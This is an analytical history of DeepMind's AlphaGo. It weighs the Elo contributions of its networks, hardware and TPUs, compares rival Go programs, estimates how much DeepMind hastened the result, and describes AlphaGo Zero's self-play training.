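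Silver told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the work began with the scientific question of whether a network could look at a position and understand what to play or who was winning. The researchers bet on whether a network with no search could beat a human player of dan rank. A dan-level player then joined the team and lost to the network. Silver had been optimistic about deep learning, but the result still surprised him deeply. After that game a win over the world champion seemed inevitable, and Silver wanted DeepMind to be the one to achieve it. He and Hassabis discussed this many times and decided to bring in more people.

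The enlarged team progressed very quickly. At the end of 2014, its combination of network and tree search was only about as strong as Pachi and Fuego. By April 2015, according to Hassabis's lecture, AlphaGo was winning more than 99% of its games against Crazy Stone and Zen, a lead of at least 800 Elo points. By comparison, Zen had gained about 230 points a year at its fastest. In October, a new version of AlphaGo beat the April version in every game.

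Silver told Hurley that the core team had about 12 people at its largest. It included researchers, engineers, Go players and specialists in making programs run efficiently, such as Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on making the networks run well on GPUs and Google's new TPUs. The paper's 20 authors also include people who managed or advised the project.

The rival programs had one to three main developers each. Rémi Coulom wrote Crazy Stone alone. Yoji Ojima wrote Zen, and Hideki Kato helped run it on larger machines. Petr Baudiš wrote most of Pachi, with contributions from Jean-loup Gailly. But the difference in total labour was smaller than the difference in team size. Twelve people working for two years would amount to 24 person-years, and AlphaGo took less because its team began with three people. By then, Coulom had been developing Crazy Stone for about nine years.

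Having people work in parallel probably helped DeepMind more than the extra person-years. One person could improve the search while another trained a larger network and a third made it run faster. The team sketched designs on a whiteboard, coded them and compared their scores on an internal leaderboard. Versions of AlphaGo played one another around the clock on Google's machines, so the researchers could soon see whether a change had made the program stronger.

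### Why DeepMind chose Go

DeepMind's earlier success was a program that learned to play Atari video games from the on-screen images. In the Oxford lecture, Hassabis said it responded to what it saw without much long-term planning. Go required both pattern recognition and planning, which made it a natural next step for a company that wanted to build general artificial intelligence. Hassabis expected to apply similar methods to health care, robotics and digital assistants.

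Hassabis also had a personal motive for working on Go. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI*, a 2026 anniversary profile in Fast Company Middle East, reports that Go had been on his mind for 20 years and that he and Silver had discussed it as students at Cambridge. Silver later joined DeepMind and worked on the Atari program before leading AlphaGo. A company with the same money and machines but different founders might easily have chosen another problem.

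In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) describes faster scientific discovery as DeepMind's real goal, and the win in Seoul as the moment it became clear that the technology was ready. An anniversary article by the head of the company is likely to make the story tidier than it was. But Hassabis did not invent the motive in hindsight, because he had already spoken of using AI to help scientists in the 2016 lecture, before anyone knew how the match would end.

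The developers of Crazy Stone and Zen sold their programs to people who would run them on home computers, so a version that needed several GPUs to play well would have had few customers. DeepMind did not have to sell AlphaGo and could design it for whatever hardware Google would provide.

The wish for quick progress also influenced AlphaGo's design. Silver had wanted from the beginning to build a system that learned from its own games, and said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that training on human games was a practical shortcut. It let the researchers study deep learning separately from reinforcement learning, and produce a strong program sooner than they could have from scratch.

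## October 2015 to March 2016: what the parts and the hardware contributed

AlphaGo and Fan Hui played ten games at DeepMind's offices in London in October 2015. Each side had an hour plus three 30-second overtime periods in the five formal games, and only the overtime periods in the five informal ones. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0, the first by 2.5 points and the others by resignation, but won the informal games only 3–2. Fan Hui had chosen the time limits, and both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

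Silver and colleagues used all ten games to rate their programs on the same scale as human players. They fixed Fan Hui's rating at 2,908, taken from a list of professionals, and the version of AlphaGo that played the match was rated 3,140. By the Elo formula, that lead gives AlphaGo a 79% chance of winning each game. This only restates the 8–2 result, because Fan Hui had played no other program in the set. With just ten games, a true chance anywhere from about 50% to 95% would fit the result. DeepMind knew the differences between its own programs much more precisely, because they played one another far more often.

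DeepMind kept the match secret until the Nature paper appeared on 27 January 2016. After seeing the games, Lee Sedol thought AlphaGo had reached the top amateur level and that he could give it a handicap of one or two stones. He was judging the October version, and DeepMind had kept working on the program.

AlphaGo and Lee played five games in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, with two hours per side and three overtime periods of 60 seconds. AlphaGo won every game except the fourth, and all five ended by resignation. Most professionals would not have considered AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. In the fourth, AlphaGo was ahead until Lee's move 78, and then played badly. Aja Huang said in June that the policy network had failed to guide the search to the right continuation, and that the team had since corrected the weakness.

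The 4–1 score is weak evidence of how much stronger AlphaGo was, because a player with an even chance in each game would win at least four out of five 19% of the time. DeepMind's tests of its own program are much better evidence of why AlphaGo won.

### Taking the program apart

Silver and colleagues removed parts of AlphaGo and measured how well the remaining program played. Every version had five seconds per move on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. Without the policy network, the search got its move probabilities from a simple pattern model, and without the value network, it judged positions by rollouts alone.

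| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Search with rollouts | 1,457 |
| Policy network without search | 1,517 |
| Search with value network | 1,655 |
| Zen | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| Search with rollouts and value network | 2,077 |
| Search with value network and policy network | 2,177 |
| Search with rollouts and policy network | 2,416 |
| Search with all three | 2,890 |

The version with rollouts alone was an MCTS program of the kind researchers had been writing since 2006. With a rating of 1,457, it was stronger than Pachi (1,298) but much weaker than Crazy Stone, so DeepMind's search was unexceptional without its networks.

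Adding the policy network to this version raised its rating by 959 points, the largest gain from any one change. The rollouts stayed the same, so the gain came from choosing better moves to search. Adding the value network instead raised the rating by 620 points. The search still took its move probabilities from the pattern model, so this gain came from judging positions more accurately.

The policy network and the search were about equally strong on their own. Together they reached an Elo rating of 2,416, around 900 points more than either alone. A deep network in 2015 could not replace tree search, since the policy network alone was about 400 points weaker than Crazy Stone.

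More surprisingly, rollouts alone did 239 points better than the value network alone when the policy network chose moves, although they did 198 points worse when the pattern model chose them. The value network was more accurate than 100 rollouts from the same position, but a search runs many thousands of rollouts and averages them over whole branches of the tree. Part of the difference may also come from the GPUs, because the policy network had all eight to itself when DeepMind removed the value network, but otherwise the two networks had to share them.

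AlphaGo played far better with both methods of evaluation than with either alone. Silver and colleagues suggest that the two complement each other, because the value network predicts the results of games between strong players that are too slow to simulate, while rollouts play out games between weaker players and score them exactly. If the two methods make different mistakes, averaging them cancels some of the error. If their errors were equally large and unrelated, the average would be off by about 30% less than either method alone.

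### Dividing the credit between the networks

Adding the policy and value networks to the version that used only rollouts raised its rating by 1,433 Elo points. How much each network contributed depends on which one is added first.

| Order | Gain from the policy network | Gain from the value network |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network first | 959 | 474 |
| Value network first | 813 | 620 |
| Average of the two orders | 886 | 547 |

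Each network adds 146 fewer points when the other is already present, because their effects partly overlap. A policy network keeps the search away from many bad moves, and a value network can also steer the search away from them once it has evaluated the positions they lead to. Since the 146 points belong to neither network in particular, a reasonable way to split them is to average each network's gain when added first and when added second. This gives the policy network about 62% of the joint gain.

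Another way to measure a part's contribution is to remove it from the finished program. AlphaGo lost 813 points without its policy network, 713 without its rollouts and 474 without its value network. By this measure, rollouts were more important than the value network. But they do not explain why AlphaGo arrived in 2015, because Go programs had used them for more than twenty years. To explain the date, we need to know how much the newer parts added to those that programmers already had.

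The policy network with rollouts was 487 points above Crazy Stone, enough to win about 94% of the games between them. AlphaGo therefore did not need the value network to overtake every other program. But on DeepMind's scale, this version was 492 points below the professional Fan Hui and would have won about one game in 18 against him. Even if the scale is off by 200 points, this version would still have been the clear underdog.

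These figures describe the networks' roles during play, not their training. DeepMind trained the value network on the policy network's games and could not have made one this good without a policy network. Part of the value network's 547 points therefore depends on the earlier advance in move prediction.

The ratings may exaggerate the differences too. The versions of AlphaGo shared most of their code and many of their weaknesses, so a small improvement could win more games against another version than against a person. DeepMind had also tuned the search for all three components. A team without a value network would have tuned its program accordingly, and would probably have reached a rating above 2,416.

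In the first trial in 2014, Maddison's network predicted expert moves almost as well as AlphaGo's. Yet with rollouts it was only about as strong as Pachi and Fuego, which puts it roughly 1,100 points below the later version's 2,416. By then DeepMind had replaced very simple rollouts with better ones, improved the search, used eight GPUs instead of one and given the program more time per move. The 2014 network was narrower, which could also account for some of the gain. But much of the improvement must have come from engineering around the network, and a team of specialists could do that work much faster than one or two people.

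### Adding more GPUs

DeepMind also ran the full program on different amounts of hardware, with two seconds per move.

| Machines | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| One | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| One | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| One | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Cluster | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| Cluster | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| Cluster | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Cluster | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

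The largest cluster had 35 times as many GPUs and 40 times as many CPUs as the eight-GPU machine. Its rating was 278 points higher, or about 54 points for each doubling of the GPUs. Removing the value network from the eight-GPU machine lowered its rating by 474 points, considerably more than the cluster's extra hardware added.

The two-GPU machine was rated 809 points above Crazy Stone, enough to win more than 99% of games. This lead is probably a little too large, because Crazy Stone's rating comes from a DeepMind test with five seconds per move and the two-GPU machine's from one with two seconds. DeepMind seems to have tied the two sets of ratings together by fixing the eight-GPU machine at 2,890 in both, despite the difference in thinking time. If each doubling of thinking time is worth about 100 points, as it was for MCTS programs in the middle of their range, the correction would be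 about 130 points, which would still leave the two-GPU machine nearly 700 points ahead.

The cluster did make a difference against Fan Hui. A single machine was probably close to his level, but with the cluster DeepMind could expect to win the match. By DeepMind's ratings, the eight-GPU machine had a 47% chance of winning each game and about a 45% chance of winning a five-game match. The 176-GPU cluster had a 79% chance in each game and about a 93% chance in the match. Fan Hui's rating is very uncertain, which makes these estimates uncertain too, and the extra hardware may have mattered less in long games than at a few seconds per move.

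On a single machine, the same program would therefore still have been the first able to compete with professionals, perhaps winning or losing narrowly. A few more months of work would probably have added as much strength as the cluster did, since by March AlphaGo had gained more than twice the 250 points that separated the cluster from the single machine.

### Why one GPU did so badly

The second GPU added 557 points, while the next 278 together added only 430. At about 3 milliseconds per position, the second GPU doubled the number of times a network could be run in two seconds, from about 670 to 1,330. The next doubling, from two GPUs to four, added only 112 points. Returns normally diminish in tree search, but rarely this abruptly.

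Silver and colleagues give no reason for the jump. The most likely reason is that AlphaGo's two networks had to share the GPU on a single-GPU machine, while a machine with two GPUs can give each network its own. On the eight-GPU machine, DeepMind assigned two GPUs to the policy network and six to the value network.

If the networks' outputs arrive too late, the search relies on the pattern model and rollouts, and the program plays much of the time like the version rated 1,457. That would explain why the complete program with one GPU was 235 points weaker than the eight-GPU version with no value network.

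AlphaGo also evaluated positions one at a time to get each answer quickly. Maddison's program, which used batches, evaluated about 850 per second on one GPU, against roughly 330 for AlphaGo's somewhat larger network. Someone with only one GPU could have used batches, trained smaller networks or left out the value network. DeepMind got the rating of 2,181 by running a program designed for eight GPUs on one, so the rating is a low estimate of what a single GPU could support. Even so, it was about 250 points above Crazy Stone, or a little over 100 after the correction for thinking time.

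The CPUs also mattered, because they ran the rollouts and maintained the search tree. With eight GPUs but only one search thread, AlphaGo was rated 2,203, nearly as low as with one GPU and 40 threads. A program that combined networks with rollouts needed a reasonable number of both CPUs and GPUs, but beyond that, more of either added little.

### The chips in Seoul

During the match with Lee Sedol, the public did not know what hardware AlphaGo was using. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gave 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, the configuration from the October match against Fan Hui. The Economist reported 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Hassabis wrote on Twitter after the second game that AlphaGo was using roughly the same computing power as it had against Fan Hui, because spreading the search over more machines brought diminishing returns.

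Two months later Google revealed that AlphaGo had run on its own custom chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Jouppi (2016), in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, wrote that the chip had let AlphaGo work much faster and look further ahead between moves. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Google's new chip a game changer for AI?* noted that Google had not mentioned the chips at the time of the match, and that early tests of AlphaGo had used GPUs. The number of TPUs came out only in 2017, when *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reported that the version that beat Lee had used 48 TPUs, spread over many machines, instead of the 176 GPUs used in October.

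Google built the TPU for its data centres, not for Go. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, trace it to a 2013 forecast that Google would have to double its data centres' capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. The company designed and installed the chip in 15 months and had it running by 2015.

The TPU is fast because it does less than a GPU. Training changes a network's weights by tiny amounts, which requires precise decimal numbers. A finished network usually works almost as well if each weight is rounded to one of 256 values, and a chip needs much less circuitry and energy to multiply these small whole numbers. The first TPU had 65,536 multipliers of this kind. Jouppi and colleagues used AlphaGo as one of their six test programs. The TPU ran both convolutional networks in the set about 25 times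 as fast as one processor of the K80, a GPU that Google also had in its data centres.

If the October GPUs were similar to the K80, the 48 TPUs had the capacity of about 1,200 of them, nearly seven times the October capacity. The power figures support this comparison. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, give a power rating of over 40,000 watts for the 176 GPUs and about 10,000 for the 48 TPUs. Jouppi and colleagues list 1,838 watts for a server with eight K80 processors and 861 watts for one with four TPUs. At those ratings, 176 GPUs would come to about 40,400 watts and 48 TPUs to about 10,300.

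This is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's statement that the computing power was similar, unless he was comparing the number of machines or the cost. He also had a reason to be vague, since Google had not yet announced the chip.

### How AlphaGo improved in five months

In tests with five seconds per move, the October version had a rating of 3,144 and the March version 3,739, a difference that corresponds to the March version winning 97% of games. Andy Okun reported from a 2017 Go summit in Wuzhen that, according to David Silver, the March version could give the October version three handicap stones. Silver warned that a handicap between versions does not necessarily carry over to games against people. Professionals at the summit suggested that AlphaGo plays slackly when it is ahead, which would give a weaker version more chances to lose the lead its handicap provides.

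Faster chips were only one of the changes. In 2017 Silver and colleagues listed several others.

- The value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played with its tree search. In October it had learned from games that the policy network played without any search.
- DeepMind repeated this procedure several times, so that each improved version produced the games for the next value network.
- Both networks had 256 filters per layer instead of 192.
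- DeepMind trained both networks for longer.

The change in the value network's training could have been very important. In the October tests, the search was nearly 1,400 points stronger than the policy network alone, so games played with the search gave a much better indication of who should win from a position.

The October scaling test gives a rough estimate of how much the TPUs contributed during play. The wider networks needed about 1.8 times as much computation per position, so the sevenfold increase in capacity let AlphaGo evaluate nearly four times as many positions, or almost two doublings. Each doubling had added about 67 points between 112 and 280 GPUs, and about 42 points between 176 and 280. At those rates, the TPUs would have added 80 to 130 points, roughly a fifth of the total gain.

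The true figure could lie outside that range. The cluster in the October test gained CPUs along with GPUs, so its results don't separate their effects. A better value network might make each extra evaluation more useful. But the gain per doubling was still falling at 280 GPUs, so the next two doublings might have added less than 80 points. Without TPUs, DeepMind might have kept the narrower networks, which would have recovered some of the lost speed but been less accurate.

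The effect on the match with Lee would probably have been moderate. If AlphaGo's 4–1 win reflected its real strength, it had an 80% chance of winning each game and a 94% chance of winning a five-game match. Taking away 130 points would have reduced these chances to 65% and 77%. AlphaGo would still have been the favourite, but a loss would not have been very surprising. DeepMind could then have tried again a few months later with a stronger program.

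### What the TPU could do for training

The first TPU could not train a neural network, as Fortune (2017) reported when Google introduced a second version that could. Jouppi and colleagues say that Google bought ordinary GPUs for training while it developed the first chip. DeepMind must therefore have adjusted the weights of AlphaGo's networks on other hardware, most likely GPUs. It still used 64 GPUs for this step in AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor.

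Making AlphaGo also meant generating games. A program that plays against itself runs finished networks without changing their weights, which is what the TPU was designed to do. The March value network depended on games played with tree search, which take many network evaluations per move. Running those games on TPUs could have let DeepMind produce more of them, or fit more rounds of improvement into five months. If so, the chip would have improved the value network's accuracy as well as the speed of the search in Seoul.

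DeepMind has not published which chips generated the training games, how many games there were or how much computation they took. It also has not published a rating for the March program on the October GPUs, or for the October program on TPUs. Either rating would have separated the gain from faster play from the gain from better networks. The estimate of 80 to 130 points covers only the speed of play in the match, so anything the TPU contributed by producing training games is counted in the other 465 to 515 points.

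## 2015 to 2017: how close other teams were

Other Go programmers had read the same two papers of December 2014 and drawn much the same conclusion as DeepMind. When members of the Go programmers' mailing list discussed the paper by Maddison and colleagues, Mark Wagner expected many of them to try to combine a neural network with MCTS within months. Hugh Perkins estimated that renting enough GPUs would cost about $2,000 to train DeepMind's network and about $125 to train Clark and Storkey's. If these programmers were all heading towards AlphaGo's design, DeepMind's investment brought the result forward by months or a few years.

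### Darkforest at Facebook

The closest known rival was Darkforest, which Yuandong Tian developed at Facebook. *Deep Zen Go*, a forum thread by pookpooi (2016), summarises an interview in which Tian called Darkforest a one-man project, started from scratch in 2015. The Darkforest paper, *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015), has two authors, Tian and Zhu.

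Darkforest's network had 12 layers, like Maddison's, but 384 filters per layer instead of 128. It was trained to predict the next three moves. Its best accuracy on the next move was 57.1%, only two percentage points above Maddison's. But training on two or three moves instead of one raised its win rate against Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points.

Tian and Zhu trained on four GPUs in a single machine, and a network played well after about two weeks. That is about 56 GPU-days, compared with roughly 1,050 for the AlphaGo network trained to imitate human moves. Reaching the full 57.1% accuracy in predicting moves took at least six weeks, since it required hundreds of training periods of five to six hours each.

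Without any search, the best version won 73% of its games against Pachi running 100,000 rollouts per move. Maddison's network had won 11% at that setting, and AlphaGo's self-play network won 85%. The best version also held a rank of 3 dan on the KGS server. So a very small team with four GPUs was at most a few months behind DeepMind in choosing moves.

Darkforest's search was much further behind. With MCTS, 44 GPUs and 13 seconds per move, Darkforest reached 5 dan, which Tian and Zhu considered level with Zen and Crazy Stone. AlphaGo without its value network, running on eight GPUs, was rated 487 Elo points above Crazy Stone. Darkforest searched only the three or five moves its network rated highest at each position, and Tian and Zhu acknowledged that these might not include the one local move that saves or kills a group. They also built a fast pattern model for the rollouts. It predicted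 25% of expert moves, about the same as AlphaGo's, but worked less well in their program than Pachi's hand-written rules.

Above all, Darkforest had no value network and judged positions by rollouts. Tian and Zhu suggested, as future work, training one network to choose moves and another to evaluate positions. But the suggestion appears in a version of their paper that already cites DeepMind's Nature article, so it is weak evidence that they would have come up with the idea on their own.

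### Networks in other programs by January 2016

On 10 January 2016, 17 days before the Nature paper appeared, eight programs played a tournament on KGS. Zen won, DolBaram came second and Darkforest third. According to the organiser's report, *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016), Darkforest lost to Zen on time in a winning position. Winning that game would have put Darkforest level with DolBaram and ahead of Zen. Hiroshi Yamashita's Aya used a 12-layer network on one consumer GPU, and HiraBot also used neural-network data. At least three of the eight entrants therefore had networks before anyone outside DeepMind's circle knew about AlphaGo's win.

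In January an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS, reportedly because of a neural network. By the end of February, pookpooi listed Zen at 7 dan on just 24 processor cores. That was one rank, or about 230 Elo points, above Crazy Stone's level in 2014. It's uncertain whether the network caused the gain, because Yoji Ojima may have improved other parts of Zen at the same time.

Handicap games suggest a gain of similar size. A list of games hosted by CWI, a Dutch research institute, shows that in March 2015 DolBaram beat the 9-dan professional Cho Chikun with four stones, while Crazy Stone lost to Cho with three. A year later Zen beat Koichi Kobayashi, also 9 dan, with three stones, and Darkforest lost with three. The smallest handicap with which programs could beat such players had fallen to three stones, after staying at four since 2012.

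By then Zen, Darkforest and Crazy Stone all used networks to choose moves. Uberdude (2016), posting in the forum thread *Darkforest and Zen 3 stones vs Kobayashi Koichi 9p*, believed that none of these programs had yet reproduced AlphaGo's value network.

### An earlier attempt at a value network

At least one programmer outside DeepMind had tried to build something similar. In December 2014, Detlef Schmicker, who worked on the open-source program Oakfoam, said that networks might make good evaluators but that the data to train them was hard to get. Two months later, Schmicker described a network with the same layers as Clark and Storkey's that predicted the owner of every point and the probability of each final score. Adding up the probabilities of all the winning scores gave the chance of winning for any komi. Schmicker hoped that one run of the network would replace 1,000 rollouts while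 taking only as much computation as two.

The weakness was in the data. Schmicker labelled each of 800,000 positions by playing 500 rollouts from it, so the network would have learned the rollouts' mistakes too. It would have evaluated positions faster than rollouts do, but not much more accurately.

The mailing list's reaction to the Nature paper by Silver and colleagues suggests that few people expected the value network. Hideki Kato, who worked on Zen with Ojima, called training one an interesting idea. Another member wrote that it did what computer Go had failed to do for over 20 years. Petr Baudiš, who wrote Pachi, thought that even a tenth of the computation DeepMind used would be a problem for an individual programmer. Rémi Coulom had already spent heavily on GPUs for Crazy Stone but did not expect to catch up with AlphaGo, whose hardware Coulom priced at about a million dollars. The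 methods that DeepMind had tried and abandoned would have cost still more.

### The followers

David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, predicted on the same list that several programs of similar strength would exist within a year. Two of them had beaten strong professionals in even games by the end of 2016.

| Program | First even-game win against a professional | First against a top professional | Team | Hardware for play |
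|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | October 2015, Fan Hui | March 2016, Lee Sedol | Core team of about 12 | 176 GPUs, later 48 TPUs |
| Fine Art | August 2016, online | November 2016, Jiang Weijie, online | 13 people | Less than DeepMind had published |
| DeepZenGo | November 2016, Cho Chikun | March 2017, Yuta Iyama | Zen's developers, a company and a university group | 2 processors and 4 GPUs against Cho |

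Liu Yongsheng, who led the Fine Art team at the Chinese internet company Tencent, gave the program's history in an interview with Synced (2017). On 28 January 2016, the day after the Nature paper appeared, a Tencent vice-president asked Liu about building a Go program. Liu knew little about the subject and spent the Lunar New Year holiday reading about it. At its first demonstration on 4 March, the program played at about 5 kyu, and by the end of June it had passed amateur 6 dan. It beat its first professional on 23 August, less than seven months after the vice-president's question.

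In November Fine Art won one game and lost one against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, and then beat Park Junghwan, the top Korean, five games to one. By 9 March 2017 it had won 16 of 21 games against Ke, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI wins computer Go tournament* (2017). Fine Art played all these games on Tencent's own server, and a professional may take an online game less seriously than a formal match. But its record against Ke leaves little doubt that it was strong.

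Liu said the program's overall architecture, including the value network, "more or less follows" the one DeepMind had published. The team added its own methods for generating training data using Tencent's cloud service, and professionals helped find the program's mistakes.

DeepZenGo also followed DeepMind openly. On 1 March 2016 the Japanese company Dwango announced that it would support Zen, which until then had been a personal project without the resources for deep learning. Dwango assigned its own specialist, and a deep-learning group at the University of Tokyo joined. The team estimated that AlphaGo was 500 Elo points stronger than Zen and aimed to beat AlphaGo in six to twelve months.

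In November DeepZenGo lost a three-game match to Cho Chikun 2–1. Cho was 60 and past the peak of a great career, so DeepZenGo's one win is better evidence that it played at professional strength than that it was better than the best players. It ran on two Xeon processors and four Titan X GPUs, according to computer-go.info, a website that records games between people and programs. In March 2017 it beat Iyama, the leading player in Japan, but lost to Park and to Mi Yuting of China.

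The loss to Mi shows how much a value network depends on its data. In the mailing-list thread *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting* (Morawiecki, 2017), Kato explained that DeepZenGo's value network had learned from games with a komi of 7.5 points, while the tournament used 6.5. The mismatch could cause errors in close games and was not easy to correct. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, another Go programmer, commented that training a network only meant running somebody else's software for two to four weeks, and that the problem was getting data for the other komi. Schmicker had seen the same difficulty in 2014.

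More teams soon reached this level. In August 2017, the Taiwanese program CGI finished ahead of both DeepZenGo and Fine Art in the preliminary round of a tournament, the American Go E-Journal reported. DeepZenGo then beat CGI in the final.

### How long the result might have taken without DeepMind

By 2016, other teams could get the hardware and skilled people needed to build a program like AlphaGo. Tencent's team was about as large as DeepMind's and started with almost no knowledge of computer Go. DeepZenGo won an even game against a 9-dan professional using only four GPUs.

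But the followers had advantages that DeepMind had lacked. They had a description of a working training procedure, so they could avoid repeating DeepMind's failed attempt to train a value network on the results of human games. They knew the finished program would be strong enough to justify the cost. Their sponsors also had a reason to pay, because AlphaGo had made Go programs famous. Tencent and Dwango both committed after the Nature paper. Before it, Facebook had the money and the GPUs but left the work largely to one researcher. The speed of imitation is therefore good evidence of how hard AlphaGo was to build in 2016, but much weaker evidence of when somebody else would have tried.

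For a rough estimate of the delay, suppose that DeepMind never starts the project, its Go specialists don't pursue it elsewhere, and image recognition research continues as it did. Clark and Storkey still publish their network in December 2014. Darkforest still reaches its actual strength by January 2016, although Tian and Zhu drew on Maddison's paper and might have needed a few more months without it.

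DeepMind combined its first network with tree search at the end of 2014, beat Fan Hui ten months later, and beat Lee Sedol five months after that. In January 2016, Darkforest was at least as far along as DeepMind had been at the end of 2014, so a company that formed a full team at that point could have followed the same timetable.

| What happens without DeepMind | First even-game win against a professional | Win against a top player | Delay |
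|---|---|---|---|
| A company forms a full team in early 2016 and works as fast as DeepMind did | End of 2016 | Spring 2017 | A little over a year |
| The company decides a year later, or its team needs an extra year to find a way to train a value network | End of 2017 | Spring 2018 | About two years |
| No company pays, and programs gain one handicap stone a year | 2018 or 2019 | About 2020 | Three to four years |

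The last row starts from Zen's three-stone win over Kobayashi in March 2016. At one stone a year, the pace of 2015 to 2016, programs would have been level with Kobayashi in 2019. The row allows an extra year for the best players and assumes that weaker professionals would have lost a little sooner. Programmers were adding networks to their programs in 2015 to 2016, and without a value network the pace might have slowed again, as it did after 2012. But GPUs were becoming cheaper, so by 2019 more people could have afforded the computation that Baudiš considered out of reach in 2016.

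The most likely delay seems to be about two years, within a range of one to four. In the first row, a company would have to make a large commitment to Go without AlphaGo's example, and its team would have to find a working value network as quickly as a group that included several of the field's most experienced researchers. In the last row, everyone would have to overlook or give up on an evaluator that Schmicker had already tried to build, even as better policy networks made good training games easier to produce. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about DeepMind's specialists. If David Silver and Aja Huang had taken the same idea to another laboratory with plenty of GPUs, the delay could have been less than a year.

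## 2017 to 2026: self-play from scratch and the falling cost of strong play

While Tencent and the developers of Zen were copying AlphaGo's design, DeepMind was replacing most of it. In October 2017 the company announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and learned entirely from games against itself. Silver and Hassabis reported that after three days of training it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. It played on 4 TPUs, while the older version had used 48.

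A perfect score shows only that the gap was large. A program with a 97% chance of winning each game, equivalent to a lead of about 600 Elo points, would win all 100 games only about 5% of the time, so the lead was probably at least that large.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network with two outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, describes the network's input as 17 grids instead of 48, showing only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is. AlphaGo Zero therefore has to learn about liberties and ladders for itself. It also plays no rollouts, so the search relies on the network's estimate alone to evaluate new positions (Plaat, 2020).

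Training repeats four steps.

1. The program plays 25,000 games against itself, running 1,600 simulations of its tree search before each move.
2. For every position, it records what share of the simulations the search gave to each move, and later adds the result of the game.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those shares and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the result.
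4. The new network plays 400 games against the current one and replaces it if it wins at least 55%.

The quantity that training reduces is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖*θ*‖²,

where *z* is the result, *v* the network's estimate of it, *π*(*a*) the search's share for move *a*, and *p*(*a*) the network's probability for that move. The last term keeps the weights *θ* small, which discourages memorising.

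Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 30%. The search finds a strong reply to A, and runs 1,120 of its 1,600 simulations on B and 400 on A. Training then moves the network towards 70% for B and 25% for A. The next search starts with better probabilities and can look further ahead, which gives the network something new to learn.

DeepMind's self-play training in 2015 judged every move by the result of the whole game, whereas the search provides a separate correction for each position. By March 2016, DeepMind was training the value network on games played with tree search, but it was not yet training the policy network on the moves the search selected.

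The three-day version played 4.9 million games. DeepMind trained a second version, with twice as many layers, for 40 days and 29 million games. It used 64 GPUs to adjust the weights and TPUs to play the games, but did not say how many TPUs. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) therefore calls the total cost unknown, but gives the speed of each self-play worker as about 2.5 moves per second. If a game lasts 200 moves, the three-day run would have needed about 1,500 workers.

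Facebook's GPUs, Nvidia V100s from 2017, ran at roughly half that speed. The three-day run would have taken about 9,000 GPU-days on them. The AlphaGo of October 2015 took 2,000 or more on older, slower GPUs. AlphaGo Zero became much stronger than that version, so the two totals are for different levels of play. But learning from scratch took a lot of computing, and starting from human games probably saved DeepMind a great deal of it in 2015.

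### What the 2016 design had lacked

DeepMind tested two changes to AlphaGo Zero's network, separately and together. One was to combine the policy and value networks, which Plaat reports improved the program by about 600 Elo points. The combined network predicted moves slightly less accurately but judged positions better. Its shared layers have to serve both tasks, which makes it harder for them to memorise the answers to either one. The combined network also produces both outputs in a single run.

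The second change, from an ordinary convolutional network to a residual one, added more than 600 points. In a residual network, each block of layers calculates a change to its input and adds it to that input:

output = *x* + *f*(*x*).

A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. During training, corrections can pass backwards through this addition without shrinking, so researchers can train much deeper networks. The version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for three days had about 40 layers, whereas AlphaGo's policy network had 13. Image-recognition researchers published the residual design in December 2015, two months after AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui. A computer from 2012 could have run such a network, so researchers had lacked the know-how rather than the hardware.

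DeepMind's ratings show how much the program improved after the Lee Sedol match, on far fewer chips.

| Program | Training began with | Chips for play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | Human games | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Human games | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | Human games | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Random play | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

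AlphaGo Master won 60 online games against professionals without a loss, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie 3–0. It was rated 1,119 points above the March 2016 version, close to the combined gain from the two network changes. This comparison is rough, because gains measured in one program may not carry over to another. DeepMind made AlphaGo far stronger with a twelfth of the chips while still using human games.

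Human games were therefore not the main weakness of the 2016 design, although they eventually limited it, because beyond a certain level predicting human moves more accurately was no longer the way to improve. When DeepMind trained a version of AlphaGo Zero on human games, it learned faster at first but ended up weaker than the self-taught version. Tian and colleagues trained a self-taught network that soon agreed with professionals on about 46% of moves, and it kept getting stronger while that figure stayed the same.

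### The network without search

Without searching any moves ahead, the network from the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 3,055. That is 147 points above the figure DeepMind used for Fan Hui, which implies a 70% chance of beating him in each game if ratings between programs carry over to people. The network alone was roughly as strong as the 176-GPU version of AlphaGo from October 2015, whose own policy network was rated 1,517 without search.

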